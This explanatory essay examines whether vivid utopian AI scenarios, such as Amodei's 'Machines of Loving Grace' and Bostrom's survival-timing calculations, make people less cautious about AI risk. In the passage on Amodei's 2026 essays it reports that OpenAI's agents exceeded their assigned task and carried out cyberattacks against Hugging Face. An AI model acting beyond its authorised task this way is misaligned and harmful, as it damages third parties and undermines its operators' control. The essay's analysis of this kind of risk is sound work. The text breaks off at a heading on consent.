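# Do vivid pictures of an AI paradise make people less cautious about AI?

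## The claim that pictures of an AI paradise make people less careful

A wish-fulfilment scenario is a detailed picture of a future in which AI satisfies people's deepest wishes, such as freedom from disease, ageing, work or want. In October 2024, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which he imagined the defeat of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan. The essay circulated widely in the technical and popular press, as Barkett recounts in *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026).

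Many people who build advanced AI, Amodei among them, also warn that it could do enormous harm. Some critics argue that scenarios like his make readers readier to accept that danger. Governments and companies are now deciding how fast to build these systems and which tests to demand first, so it matters whether the critics are right. Their argument bundles together four effects of a wish-fulfilment scenario:

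1. It makes the good outcome seem likelier.
2. It makes the prize seem larger.
3. It makes the dangers seem smaller, or draws attention away from them.
4. It leaves people feeling that the work is over, so that they prepare less.

Together, these effects form a chain. A reader pictures a world without cancer, comes to expect it, wants it badly, stops thinking about what could go wrong and sees no need for safety tests or new laws. Any of these steps can fail. A reader may enjoy the picture without expecting it to come true, or may expect it and still worry. But each effect could also make someone less careful on its own. Someone who thinks an AI paradise is very unlikely might still want it enough to accept a large risk for a small chance of it.

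A reader can come to think an AI paradise more likely without thinking disaster less likely, because there is a third possibility, that AI turns out to be an ordinary technology with ordinary effects. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader gives paradise a 20 per cent chance, disaster 10 per cent and an ordinary future 70 per cent. After reading a utopian essay, he may raise paradise to 40 per cent and lower the ordinary future to 50, which makes him more hopeful but no less worried about disaster. Or he may raise paradise to 40 per cent and also double his estimate of disaster to 20, leaving 40 for an ordinary future, because he reasons that a machine able to end ageing could also do a great deal of damage.

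### A good reason or a bias

A patient with a fatal illness might reasonably accept an operation that kills one patient in twenty, though she would refuse the same odds for a sore knee. A person's risk cut-off is the highest probability of disaster at which she would still go ahead, and it should rise with what she stands to gain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has used similar reasoning to calculate how much AI risk a much longer life would justify. On this reading, someone who becomes less cautious after learning what AI could do has taken a relevant fact into account.

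On the other interpretation, which is the only one that describes a bias, the description changes her judgement without supplying evidence. The usually suspected cause is vividness, meaning how concrete, detailed and emotionally gripping a description or mental image is. For example, a page about a grandmother who recognises her family again after an AI-designed treatment for dementia gives the reader no evidence about whether such a treatment is coming. One way to separate the two interpretations is to compare that page with a plain sentence making the same claim. If both move readers equally, the claim itself explains the effect. If the page moves them further, the difference needs another explanation.

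When a vivid description changes someone's estimate of a probability, bias is the most likely explanation. A change in how much someone values the outcome is harder to judge, because people don't always know how much they would value something until they picture it in detail. Someone who has never thought seriously about having thirty more healthy years may learn from a vivid description that she wants them.

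A large benefit justifies a risk only if taking the risk is necessary to get it. If two more years of testing would make a system safer and the cures would still be achievable afterward, the size of the benefit is mostly a reason to test, though people who die during those two years would miss out on it.

### Caution, readiness, imagination and expectation

Caution here means willingness to delay, restrict, test or forgo AI to avoid harm. Public readiness is the extent to which people understand what AI may bring, prepare for it and support safeguards. Enthusiasm alone does not count as readiness. A man who wants every AI laboratory closed but has no idea what they do is cautious but unready. A nurse who has learned what errors diagnostic software makes and wants her hospital to check its output is readier than he is, even if she does not want to slow AI down at all. The worry that people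 will feel the work is over mainly concerns readiness, while the other three effects mainly concern caution.

*The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes how imagining an event might affect whether people expect it to happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, observed that people who hear about the subject tend to respond by citing *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. "The movie is not believed, but it is cognitively available," he wrote. Viewers of *The Terminator* did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of its fictional nuclear war, but people who cite such films reason as if the events had happened on another planet much like Earth.

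Yudkowsky objects that stories carry no probabilities. A forecaster can give one outcome a 30 per cent chance and another 20, but a novelist has to choose a single course of events, down to the weapon in the hero's hand. The audience then gives all those details a short label and treats them as one simple possibility. Yudkowsky measures the evidence needed to single out a future in bits, each of which halves the field of possibilities. A future as specific as that of *The Matrix* might take 100 bits, and someone who starts by asking whether it will come true has skipped about 98 of them. Stories also influence which questions people ask. After a film about robot armies, viewers ask who will win, but few go on to ask what other sorts of machine mind people might build.

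Yudkowsky took his examples mostly from frightening films, and he made his argument without data on film-goers. Much of the argument also applies to utopias, since a description of 2040 in which AI has ended dementia is also only one possible future. It applies less well to company leaders' essays. Amodei presented his scenario as something he thinks could happen, and he gave reasons. A reader who believes him may be unwise to trust an expert with a stake in the matter, but is not treating fiction as evidence.

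### Older arguments about perfect ends

The argument has a political precursor in *Utopia and Violence*, an address that Karl Popper gave in Brussels in 1947. Popper attacked a line of reasoning that looks harmless. It holds that an action is rational only relative to some end, so a rational politician must first settle on a blueprint of the ideal society and then judge every measure by whether it leads there. Popper replied that science cannot determine which ideal is the right one. People with rival blueprints therefore disagree much as rival religions do, and because the ideal takes a long time to reach and the aim has to stay fixed throughout, each camp has a motive to crush the others. He also held that the misery of one generation is never a mere means to the happiness of later ones, and that "a high degree of promised happiness" does nothing to strengthen the case for treating it as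 one.

Popper's argument goes further than an accusation of bias. He denied that a bigger benefit justifies a bigger sacrifice, even when the benefit is real, at least when some people make the sacrifice and others get the benefit. The patient with the fatal illness takes a risk only for herself, but a company that builds a dangerous system takes that risk for everyone, including people who never read the essay.

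Popper's criticism applies only partly to AI scenarios. He did not object to ideals as such, and he urged his audience to fight concrete evils by direct means, such as hospitals and medical schools for disease and a minimum income for poverty. Defeating most diseases would be consistent with those aims. But building an immensely capable machine first and then waiting for it to produce cures is an indirect approach, which fits poorly with his advice.

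Isaiah Berlin argued in his 1988 lecture "The Pursuit of the Ideal" that anyone who truly believes a final solution to human problems is within reach can hardly consider any sacrifice too great for it. He thought the belief was false, because genuine goods such as liberty and equality conflict and no society can have all of them in full. Berlin and Popper were both thinking of revolutionary politics, and their evidence was historical and moral. Neither tested whether a more detailed picture of the ideal makes an ordinary person more reckless.

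Early statements of the argument about AI are scattered, and the full argument has no clear originator. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), came close to one part of it, the worry about people who think the work is over, in *God and Golem, Inc.* in 1964. In a passage that The Marginalian (2019) reproduces, he warned that the future would be a hard struggle against the limits of human intelligence and "not a comfortable hammock" with robot slaves in attendance. Wiener also used "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story in which, as the writer Samuel Arbesman retells it, a couple wish for £200 and receive it after a machine at work crushes their son to death. He drew a different lesson from the story, that people find it hard to know in advance what they want or what their words will bring about. That danger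 comes from having the wish granted, and it would exist even if nobody had pictured the result beforehand.

The computer scientist Bill Joy became more worried about new technology after hearing a utopian forecast, the opposite of the reaction critics fear. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traced his alarm to the day in 1998 when he met Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who foresees a blissful merger of people and machines. According to IT Jungle's *As I See It* (2006), the prediction unsettled Joy because he credited Kurzweil with a "proven ability to imagine and create the future". He took the forecast as evidence that very powerful technology was on its way, and he grew more afraid as he came to expect it. This is only one technologist's recollection, but it shows that a reader can come away from someone else's vision of paradise more worried than before.

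Present-day critics tend to write about power and motive. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, describes speculation about superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field) as an outlet for fantasies of omnipotence and immortality, and argues that it often has wide practical consequences. The Distributed AI Research Institute, on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, mocks company heads who promise an imminent utopia at a price of trillions of dollars. These critics may well be right about the purpose of such promises, but that doesn't establish whether the promises change anyone's estimate of risk. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk down into chains of reasoning, attributes to six speakers the view that complacency and denial delay safety work. That view concerns the effects of complacency and leaves open whether utopian pictures made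 people complacent.

### Whose caution

The public, officials and developers affect AI in different ways and have to be studied with different evidence, though critics often speak simply of "people" becoming less careful. Researchers can show members of the public a scenario and measure how their answers change. They can rarely do this with the heads of AI companies, so the main evidence about them is what they write and do. It is hard to tell cause from effect in that evidence, because a chief executive who publishes a picture of paradise has already decided to build the technology and may be using the picture to justify a choice he made for other reasons.

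Most of the research on officials concerns sociotechnical imaginaries. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, scholars of science and technology, gave this name to a society's shared visions of a desirable future attainable through science, which institutions stabilise and leaders perform in public. Such visions can guide policy even when nobody misjudges a probability. Barkett argues that once a vision is established, nobody raises alternatives, such as building AI more slowly or under other institutions, so nobody argues against them. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) report an earlier study comparing policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. The earlier study described a lock-in, in which investments have to produce returns and promises have to be kept.

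If this is right, it is an institutional form of the third effect, in which institutions overlook dangers because they no longer consider waiting an option. The evidence comes from close reading. Barkett acknowledges that his method cannot establish whether audiences are persuaded, and Oldenburg and Papyshev compare only three texts, one for each school of thought. Officials also hear several visions at once. Another study that Oldenburg and Papyshev cite examined 302 responses to the draft of the European Union's AI Act and found varied, often conflicting ideas of what AI is and how far the law should steer it. Frightening visions can also crowd out other concerns. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that stories of human extinction overshadow urgent present problems.

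Two of the texts that Oldenburg and Papyshev compare draw opposite conclusions from the hope of a better future. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the investor Marc Andreessen expects ever more technology to bring abundance and treats regulators and sceptics as obstacles. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against the unchecked development of superintelligence, holds that a better future can come only after safety and survival are secured. Defenders of hopeful stories about AI share the premise of this rival view, that a future worth having is also a reason to be careful. People who place more value on what AI might give them have more to lose if its developers get it wrong.

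## Company leaders' essays on the good AI could do

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei starts with the dangers of AI. He says he spends so much time on them because they are "the only thing standing between us" and a very good future. He thinks most people underestimate both how good and how bad AI could be. He then sets most of the dangers aside and describes how the world might look "if everything goes right".

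### What Amodei promises

All his predictions are for the five to ten years after the arrival of what he calls powerful AI, a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone on a task for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. In 2024 he thought such a system might come as early as 2026 or might take much longer.

Amodei is most confident about health, where he argues for his predictions as well as describing them. He estimates that major discoveries, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, come about once a year and together drive more than half of all progress in biology. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. Amodei infers that talent is in short supply and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten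 times as frequent. He expects 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years, but doubts that a century of progress could happen in one year, because experiments would still have to wait for cells and animals to grow.

He thinks that in that time medicine could prevent or treat nearly every natural infectious disease, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95 per cent or more, and cure most mental illness. He also thinks the human lifespan could double to 150 years. In support, he notes that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, but concedes that those gains came mostly from preventing early deaths and that slowing ageing would take different methods.

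He is less confident about what AI could do outside the laboratory. Output per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. In what he calls a dream scenario, developing economies would grow by 20 per cent a year, bringing sub-Saharan Africa to China's present level within the decade, but he says this will not happen by default. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits would reach the poorest countries in the same period. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace, since it also improves propaganda and surveillance. He admits he has no clear answer to how people will earn a living once AI does almost everything better and more cheaply.

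Amodei never puts a probability on the whole scenario, and near the end he writes that he does not know if it is realistic. He describes what one possible future might contain "if everything goes right", and a reader who forgets that condition will mistake the scenario for a forecast.

The essay is concrete but mostly not especially gripping. Amodei uses rates, lists and comparisons, with almost no scenes or characters. The exceptions are his hope that his friends' children will one day hear "disease" the way people now hear "scurvy", and his prediction that many who watch it all come true will be moved to tears.

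### Why he had avoided the subject

Before 2024 Amodei had written little about AI's benefits, and he gives four reasons. He thought market forces would deliver many of the benefits anyway, while effort could change the size of the risks. He also thought AI companies that praise AI can look like propagandists, or seem to be distracting people from its downsides. He disliked hearing other leaders talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. And he thought the trappings of science fiction made people take the subject less seriously.

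The second reason is close to what critics now say about him. He wrote the essay anyway because he thinks fear is not enough to motivate people, who also need a good outcome to rally around if they are to "rise above their squabbles". In his account, hope makes people work harder on the dangers, while the opposite worry is that a picture of paradise makes them feel the work is over. He repeats throughout that the good future will take enormous effort, including from AI companies. He follows his third reason less closely. He warns against describing practical goals in religious terms, but ends by calling his vision "a thing of transcendent beauty".

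### Where benefit turns into haste

Two other essays are useful for comparison. Andreessen (2023) wrote *Why AI Will Save the World* as an investor with money at stake, because AI is central to many of the start-ups he backs (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*). Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published a much shorter essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, in June 2025. The "singularity" in its title is a term for the point at which machine intelligence outruns human intelligence and progress becomes extremely fast.

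| Essay | How concrete the good future is | Probability given | Space for risk | Conclusion about speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024 | Dates, rates and named diseases | None for the whole | Mostly set aside, except in politics and economics | Democracies should scale up quickly to stay ahead |
| Andreessen, 2023 | Broad promises for every child, worker and leader | None; he mostly writes "will" | A long rebuttal of five fears | As fast as possible |
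| Altman, 2025 | A few examples, such as robots that build robots | None | A short passage near the end | None stated; he describes acceleration as under way |

Andreessen argues most openly that AI's benefits are a reason to hurry. He predicts that every child will have an "infinitely patient" AI tutor, that every scientist will have an AI collaborator, and that humanity will be able to take on challenges from curing all diseases to interstellar travel. He then calls the development and spread of AI "a moral obligation", in a passage that the marketing blog Adpulp quotes mockingly. If building AI is a duty to one's children, then anyone who slows it down is failing them. Fudzilla reports that he worries about failing to pursue AI with maximum force and losing ground to China. Four months later, in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he wrote that delaying AI would lead to deaths, and described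 deaths that AI could have prevented, had it not been blocked, as a form of murder.

Andreessen's conclusion depends on more than the promised benefits. Delay causes a net loss of life only if it leads to more deaths than more careful work would prevent, and Andreessen treats the number prevented as close to zero. He describes the idea of murderous software as something from the movies, and as Wladawsky-Berger (2023) recounts, he dismisses wider concern as a "moral panic" that various groups are using to demand new restrictions. He was also open about his aim. *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (Andreessen and Casado, 2023) introduced the article as an attempt to dispel fears about AI's risks. So a reader who finishes the article less worried may have accepted his explicit claim that the dangers are small, whether or not the picture of the tutor affected the reader's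 feelings.

Altman's essay is harder to classify. He expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s and writes that with these two, and good governance, people could in theory have anything else. He acknowledges that whole classes of jobs will disappear and that a small flaw in a system used by hundreds of millions of people could do great harm. He proposes that developers first solve the alignment problem, which means making sure that AI systems reliably act on what people want over the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. Taken literally, that order is cautious, but Altman doesn't explain how anyone would know that the first step was complete, or what his company should do if it took twenty years. His essay also comes closest of the three to suggesting that the hardest work is over. He reassures readers a good deal, writing that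 people can adapt to almost anything and that most of the path ahead "is now lit".

Amodei is impatient too, though mainly with medical regulators. He says authorities took nine months to approve the mRNA vaccines against COVID and arguably should have taken about two. He recommends speed in AI itself in his chapter on government, where he wants a coalition of democracies to secure the supply of chips, scale up quickly and hold back its rivals. He argues for this mainly out of fear, because he thinks AI in the hands of authoritarian states would be "too terrible to contemplate". He mentions the cures as something the coalition could offer to countries that join.

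### What the authors did next

On 26 January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of about 20,000 words on the dangers he had mostly left out in 2024 (Kahn, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, 2026). He covered AI systems that develop their own goals, small groups that use AI to make biological weapons, and governments that use it to impose total control. In his view, humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" without clear signs that its institutions can handle it (quoted in Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He estimated that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successors unaided (reproduced in Lockwood, *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*).

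Amodei also made a version of the critics' argument. As Quartz reads him, he concluded that the prize is so attractive that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow down, however large the risks. This is the second of the four effects listed, in which a bigger prize erodes caution. But he applied it to companies and governments that stand to win the prize, and he attributed it to competition. A company that fully understood the danger might still refuse to slow down if it expected its rivals to carry on.

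Eight months later, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The essay begins with the same promises as before, including cures for most major diseases within five to ten years, and adds that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years afterwards. Amodei then writes that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models, although stories like his father's usually lead into arguments for haste because they show how delay harms a particular person. Two developments had persuaded him, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their assigned task and carried out cyberattacks against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He argued that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce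 the risk of something going seriously wrong.

Altman's statements over the same summer were more mixed. According to Fortune (2026), he told an interviewer in July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, that for the first time in over a decade he was thinking about what would come after superintelligence. On 12 September, the day Amodei's essay appeared, he wrote: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators the same sort of access as employees, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

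In a sequel published on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to people who treat AI as a roll of "cosmic dice" with fixed odds of disaster and then ask whether the benefits are worth the risk. He argues that the odds depend on how developers build and test the systems, so the question is how to build AI as well as whether to. This fits the point that a large benefit justifies a risk only when there is no safer way to get it.

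Amodei still opposes a full pause, partly because of AI's benefits. In a passage that Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe development is possible. He adds that his company would stop if it no longer believed this. Eli Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, thinks developers should pause as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years, while Amodei hopes one or two years could achieve a great deal. Much of their disagreement is about how hard the technical problem is, and people can disagree about that even if they value the benefits equally.

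### Advocacy or a statement of aims

Some critics see these essays as advertising for a dangerous product. Adpulp's writer thought Andreessen had gone beyond promotion into religion. *Thanks For the Memos*, a commentary on Altman's essay, thanks him for publishing it but objects that he is trying to convince readers that everything will be fine, when by default it will not be. Warnings about AI also attract this suspicion. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto lists several interpretations of Amodei's call for a slowdown, including that it was a marketing ploy before Anthropic's expected sale of shares to the public.

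Supporters see these essays as leaders explaining what they are working towards. Losey, in *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’*, welcomed the 2024 essay as a relief from panic about a robot apocalypse. Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejects the charge that Amodei's warnings protect his market position and thinks he genuinely feels obliged to describe what is coming. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* treats the 2026 essay as a turn from optimism to sobriety. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, instead found it entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier writing.

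The hostile reading fits Andreessen best, since he set out to make people less afraid and called for AI to be developed as fast as possible. It fits Amodei less well, since he had worked on AI risk since 2016, described the benefits in detail in 2024, and was asking his own industry to slow down by 2026. Still, the two readings can both be true of him, because he may sincerely want cures and fear the technology while continuing to sell it.

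### Why the record can't settle the question

None of this shows that an essay changed anyone's caution, including its author's. Amodei became more willing to slow AI development after publishing *Machines of Loving Grace*, but the technology also changed a great deal in between, and he gives those changes as his reasons. Nobody knows whether he would have called for a slowdown sooner, later or not at all if he hadn't written the essay. His earlier reluctance doesn't support the critics either. He declined to sign the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause for six months, but he published the essay more than a year after that. He has since said that the models of the time were too weak to be dangerous in the relevant ways.

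The essays' effect on readers is even harder to judge from this record, because nobody measured what readers thought about AI's dangers before and after reading them. The people who wrote about their reactions already had strong views, and their reactions differed. Losey felt relieved. A commenter at The Free Press found Andreessen's infinitely patient robot tutor, the first and most vivid of his promises, "awful to even imagine", and proposed instead hiring three people who had lost their jobs to AI to teach each child.

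## Nick Bostrom's calculation of how much risk a much longer life would justify

Nick Bostrom made his name partly by warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. His early papers also helped to found longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future matters enormously. In his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, he considered the opposite outcome and argued that life could remain meaningful even if nobody had to work or lacked anything. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculated how high the risk of extinction could be before building superintelligence would shorten the average life of people alive today.

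### A risky operation

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease. Without bypass surgery, the patient can expect to live a few more months. The operation might kill him at once, but if it succeeds he gains many healthy years. He could also wait for a better surgeon, at the risk of dying first. Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects that comparison because someone who refuses to play is safe, while people who refuse to build superintelligence will still die of something else, as about 170,000 people do every day.

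In this analogy, the successful operation stands for a superintelligence that does what people want and develops treatments for ageing. Bostrom describes this prospect in a short wish-fulfilment scenario, asking readers to imagine regrowing the lost neurons of Alzheimer's patients and destroying tumours without side effects. He cites Amodei's 2024 essay among his sources. His arithmetic uses only death rates and weights for the quality of life, so these images don't affect it.

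He also considers only the interests of people who already exist, a version of what philosophers call a person-affecting perspective. Under an impersonal perspective, he would have to count everyone who might live in future if humanity survives as well, and extinction would then be a vastly greater loss.

### The 97 per cent cut-off

In Bostrom's simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never launch it. If they never do, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If they launch it and it goes well, the average person has about 1,400 years left. That is how long people would live on average if they died only at the rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07 per cent a year, mostly in accidents and other misfortunes.

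Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. The average person then gets 1,400 years with probability 1 − x and nothing otherwise. A launch raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so x must be below about 97 per cent. The general version also allows life to get better as well as longer:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

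- m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, here 1/40.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, here 1/1,400.
- q₀ is the quality of a year of life without superintelligence.
- q₁ is the quality of a year of life after a successful launch.

The formula works because someone with a constant yearly death rate m lives 1/m years on average. If life after the launch is as good as before, q₀ and q₁ cancel and the cut-off is again 97 per cent. If it is twice as good, the cut-off rises to 98.6 per cent.

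When the gain in lifespan is smaller, the cut-off for acceptable risk depends heavily on its size. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the cut-off would be about 33 per cent. The 150-year lifespan Amodei imagines would leave a 30-year-old with 120 years, which gives a cut-off of about 67 per cent.

### If the long life isn't certain

Bostrom assumes that any launch that doesn't kill everyone brings the long life. But superintelligence might turn out to be harmless and still fail to cure ageing. The following example, which is not Bostrom's, allows for that. Suppose that a launch that avoids disaster brings the long life only with probability p, and otherwise leaves people with their usual 40 years. A launch then raises life expectancy if:

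(1 − x) × [p × 1,400 + (1 − p) × 40] > 40

The table shows the resulting cut-offs, along with those for the smaller prize of 20 extra years.

| Chance (p) of the longer life if there is no disaster | Cut-off with 1,400 years | Cut-off with 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 77% | 5% |
| 50% | 94% | 20% |
| 100% | 97% | 33% |

Someone who thinks the long life has a 1 per cent chance should, by this calculation, accept up to a 25 per cent risk of extinction. If a utopian essay persuades her that the chance is 10 per cent, her cut-off triples, even though her opinion of the danger hasn't changed. The first effect that critics describe, making the good outcome seem more likely, could make someone less cautious in this way. With a prize of 1,400 years, it would matter most for sceptics, because moving from 50 to 100 per cent raises the cut-off by only three points. It would take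 experiments to find out whether vivid descriptions do inflate these estimates. A reader who raised her estimate because the essay contained good evidence would not be making a mistake.

### Waiting for a better surgeon

The choice between now and never treats the odds as fixed, which is the assumption Amodei later criticised in his remarks about "cosmic dice". Bostrom drops it in his next model. He assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a constant percentage each year, while people go on dying at the usual rate. Waiting makes sense until another year of deaths would cost more than another year of research would gain. He calculates the best waiting time, t, as:

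t = (1/r) × ln[x₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here x₀ is the risk of launching today, and r is the rate at which research reduces it. If research removes a fraction g of the risk each year, r is −ln(1 − g). If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting doesn't help.

Suppose research removes a tenth of the risk every year. If the risk today is 5 per cent, the best choice is to launch immediately. If it is 20 per cent, the best choice is to wait eight months, and if it is 50 per cent, a little over nine years. In the 20 per cent case, the first year of research lowers the risk by about two percentage points, which barely makes up for the people who die in the meantime.

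Very slow research can justify much longer waits if the danger is extreme. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Bostrom posted on the forum LessWrong gives a wait of 14.3 years for a 95 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year. A reader who recalculated it got about 31.4 years, which is what the formula gives.

These waiting times give a year of life a thousand years from now the same weight as next year. Bostrom also tries discounting, which means giving less weight to later years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, 40 years of life expectancy are worth about 18.2 undiscounted years, and 1,400 are worth only about 32.6. If people still had to choose between now and never, the cut-off would fall from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent. The 97 per cent figure therefore depends heavily on how much people care about life centuries from now.

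Bostrom then asks what happens if life after the launch is better as well as longer. The next table assumes a 50 per cent risk today, research that removes a tenth of it each year, and a 3 per cent discount rate. The first three waiting times are Bostrom's, and the other figures follow from his formulas.

| Quality of life after a successful launch | Best wait | Risk remaining at launch |
|---|---|---|
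| Same as now | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Ten times as good | 4.1 years | 32% |
| 1,000 times as good | 3.6 years | 34% |

Making life after AI better shortens the wait at first, but the effect soon levels off. Bostrom remarks that making it 1,000 or even 10,000 times better would change little compared with more modest improvements, because anyone who lives through a few years of research can still have that life afterward. A person who wants it badly mostly wants to survive to reach it, so she has a strong motive to reduce the risk first.

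This limits the second effect, in which a bigger prize makes people less cautious. If someone who expected no improvement in life after superintelligence is persuaded that it would be twice as good, the risk she should accept at launch rises from 15 to 25 per cent. Raising her expectation from ten times as good to 1,000 times adds only two percentage points.

Bostrom's later models divide the wait into the years before anyone can build superintelligence and a pause between building it and releasing it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to build it quickly and then pause for some months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also models safety tests and finds that people should launch sooner if the system keeps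 passing and later if it keeps failing, but he points out that testing helps only if those in charge are willing to act on the results.

### What Bostrom claims for his figures

The 97 per cent figure is the level of risk at which a launch stops raising average life expectancy in the simplest model. Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting that risk, and he writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He also lists fourteen ways a pause on AI, or a campaign for one, might backfire, such as by driving the work into secret military programmes.

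The two versions of the paper differ in how confident they sound. In the PDF on his website, Bostrom writes that "it becomes clear" that people alive now have a higher life expectancy if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. On the forum he writes that "it becomes plausible". He also opens the forum version by advising readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, and says that a full judgement would need to include important factors he left out. But in both versions he claims that the conclusion holds even under very pessimistic assumptions about disaster.

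In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström finds these qualifications too convenient. He accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which a writer makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. If readers object to the recklessness, Bostrom can say he was only working out what one perspective implies. Häggström replies that Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to publish this analysis now and leaving the question of future generations for another time. He has a point about emphasis, since Bostrom says in the abstract that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", and many people will read only the abstract.

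### Why extra years count for more than extra money

Bostrom summarises an earlier model that weighs AI's benefits against the risk of extinction, from "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024) by the economist Charles Jones. In the model, a planner who wants to maximise total welfare decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same small risk of human extinction each year. Bostrom reports that the best length of time depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer, and that the planner should tolerate a much larger total risk if AI also reduces deaths from other causes.

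Economists call the first of these factors the curvature of utility. Utility measures how well off someone is, and a graph of utility against income flattens as income rises. The amount of risk that wealth can justify depends heavily on how fast the graph flattens.

A simplified example with invented figures shows why. Suppose that a person's present life is worth 4 units of utility, that doubling her income would add 1 unit, and that a successful AI launch would double her income ten times, making it about a thousand times larger. If every doubling adds another unit, a successful launch takes her from 4 units to 14, and she should accept a risk of up to 71 per cent. But if each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, all ten together add just under 2 units. The highest risk she should accept is then about 33 per cent, and no amount of further wealth would raise it noticeably.

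Extra years add value differently from extra spending within the same lifespan. If AI doubled her remaining years at the same income, it would double the value of her remaining life to 8 units and give her a cut-off of 50 per cent, however little she cared about more money. This assumes that she values later years as much as earlier ones. Bostrom acknowledges that most people may not, and that few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. When he allows for this, using a typical figure from health economics, the 6.7-year wait in the table rises to 8.4 years.

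Promises of wealth and of long life therefore give people different reasons to take risks. Someone who already lives comfortably has little reason to risk her life to become a thousand times richer, but she might have reason to risk it to avoid growing old.

### People who aren't born yet

The restriction to living people drew the most criticism on the forum. One commenter compared it to asking what a person should do if he didn't care whether he killed others, as long as he survived. The commenter also argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked everything for a very slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

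In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting perspective is correct. He thinks it could form part of a more complicated view, and he wanted to see what it implied on its own. He added that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. Another commenter defended him by citing a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way.

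Even so, the case for launching early depends on giving almost no weight to future generations. The reader who corrected the table also calculated the best wait if people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for those generations. If the risk today is 20 per cent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait rises from eight months to eleven years. The risk at launch falls from about 19 per cent to about 6, and people alive now can still expect to live about 1,000 more years on average.

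A related objection is that the simplest model doesn't account for how deaths are distributed. Bostrom notes that the risk in his formula can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch would kill. The reader who corrected the table pointed out that the model therefore gives the same score to a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and to the certain death of 97 per cent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second plan monstrous. Bostrom answered that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected numbers match. His answer is reasonable, but in giving it he concedes that life expectancy can't settle what people ought to do.

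### Consent

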